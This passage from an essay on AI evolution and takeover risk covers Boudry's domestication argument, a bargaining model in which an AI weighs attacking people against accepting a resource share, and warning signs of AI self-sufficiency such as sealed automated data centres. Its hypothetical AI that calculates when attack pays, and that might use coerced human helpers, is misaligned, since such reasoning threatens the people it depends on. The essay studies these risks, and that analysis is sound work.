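In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry makes a different objection to evolutionary arguments about AI. People currently decide which systems to copy, so AI evolves more like a domestic animal than a wild one. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites itself and keeps promising versions, chooses among them by their scores on coding tests that people selected. Boudry thinks AI would evolve selfishness only after many generations of blind selection without human control.

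Boudry is responding partly to the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They argue that breeders chose animals for traits such as fur colour, which do not affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which does affect how easy it is to control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. But chess programs only play chess, so they are weak evidence about systems that can write code and operate robots.

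Boudry also finds it reassuring that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. That pattern may not hold for a parasite with a second host, and robots could be a second host for AI.

Substrate-needs convergence would not be self-undermining, because machines would improve the conditions they depend on. As long as people make and repair the machines, the same kind of selection should favour systems that keep workers alive and willing to work. The argument therefore applies fully only after AI becomes self-sufficient. Even then, selection has no foresight, so it could favour machines that poison their own surroundings, as the acid-producing bacteria did. The argument identifies a pressure that designers would have to resist, but the 500-year estimate is not based on any measurement of that pressure's strength.

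### Time, bargaining power and warning signs

While AI depends on people, people have time to find out whether its goals are dangerous and to correct them. But that is also when companies earn the most by removing the dependence. A chip manufacturer that replaces its engineers keeps the savings, but everyone shares the loss of protection, just as Hardin's herders share the loss of grass. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, suggests banning robots that can do the physical jobs only people can do now, partly to "make sure the computers still need us to maintain them". Such a ban would have to cover every country with a chip or robotics industry, and people would lose whatever those robots could do for them.

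An AI that depends on people should also accept a smaller share of resources in exchange for not attacking them. Suppose an AI can either attack now or accept a guaranteed share of the resources it wants. If an attack would succeed 60 percent of the time, the AI accepts only a share above 60 percent. If its dependence on people cuts that chance to 5 percent, a share just above 5 percent is enough. The share can be smaller still if the AI values each additional resource less than the last. For example, if its satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, it needs only about 36 percent in the first case and 0.25 percent in the second. But the AI has to believe that people will keep the agreement, and people have to believe that the AI will still keep it once it can manage without them.

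The physical work of becoming self-sufficient should be easier to observe than an AI's intentions. Neyer suggests watching for a sealed data centre in which machines make every repair and people supply only discarded electronics for parts. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. Cotra wants researchers to map the entire process of producing AI, count the people it still needs and track how that number falls.

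Such signs would show how much an AI could do without people, but not whether it meant to harm them. A harmless AI and a dangerous one could produce the same automated factory, because the owner wants the factory either way. Cotra still considers it useful to count the people needed to keep AI running. If it takes a million, an AI would have to control an entire industry, but if it takes a thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough.
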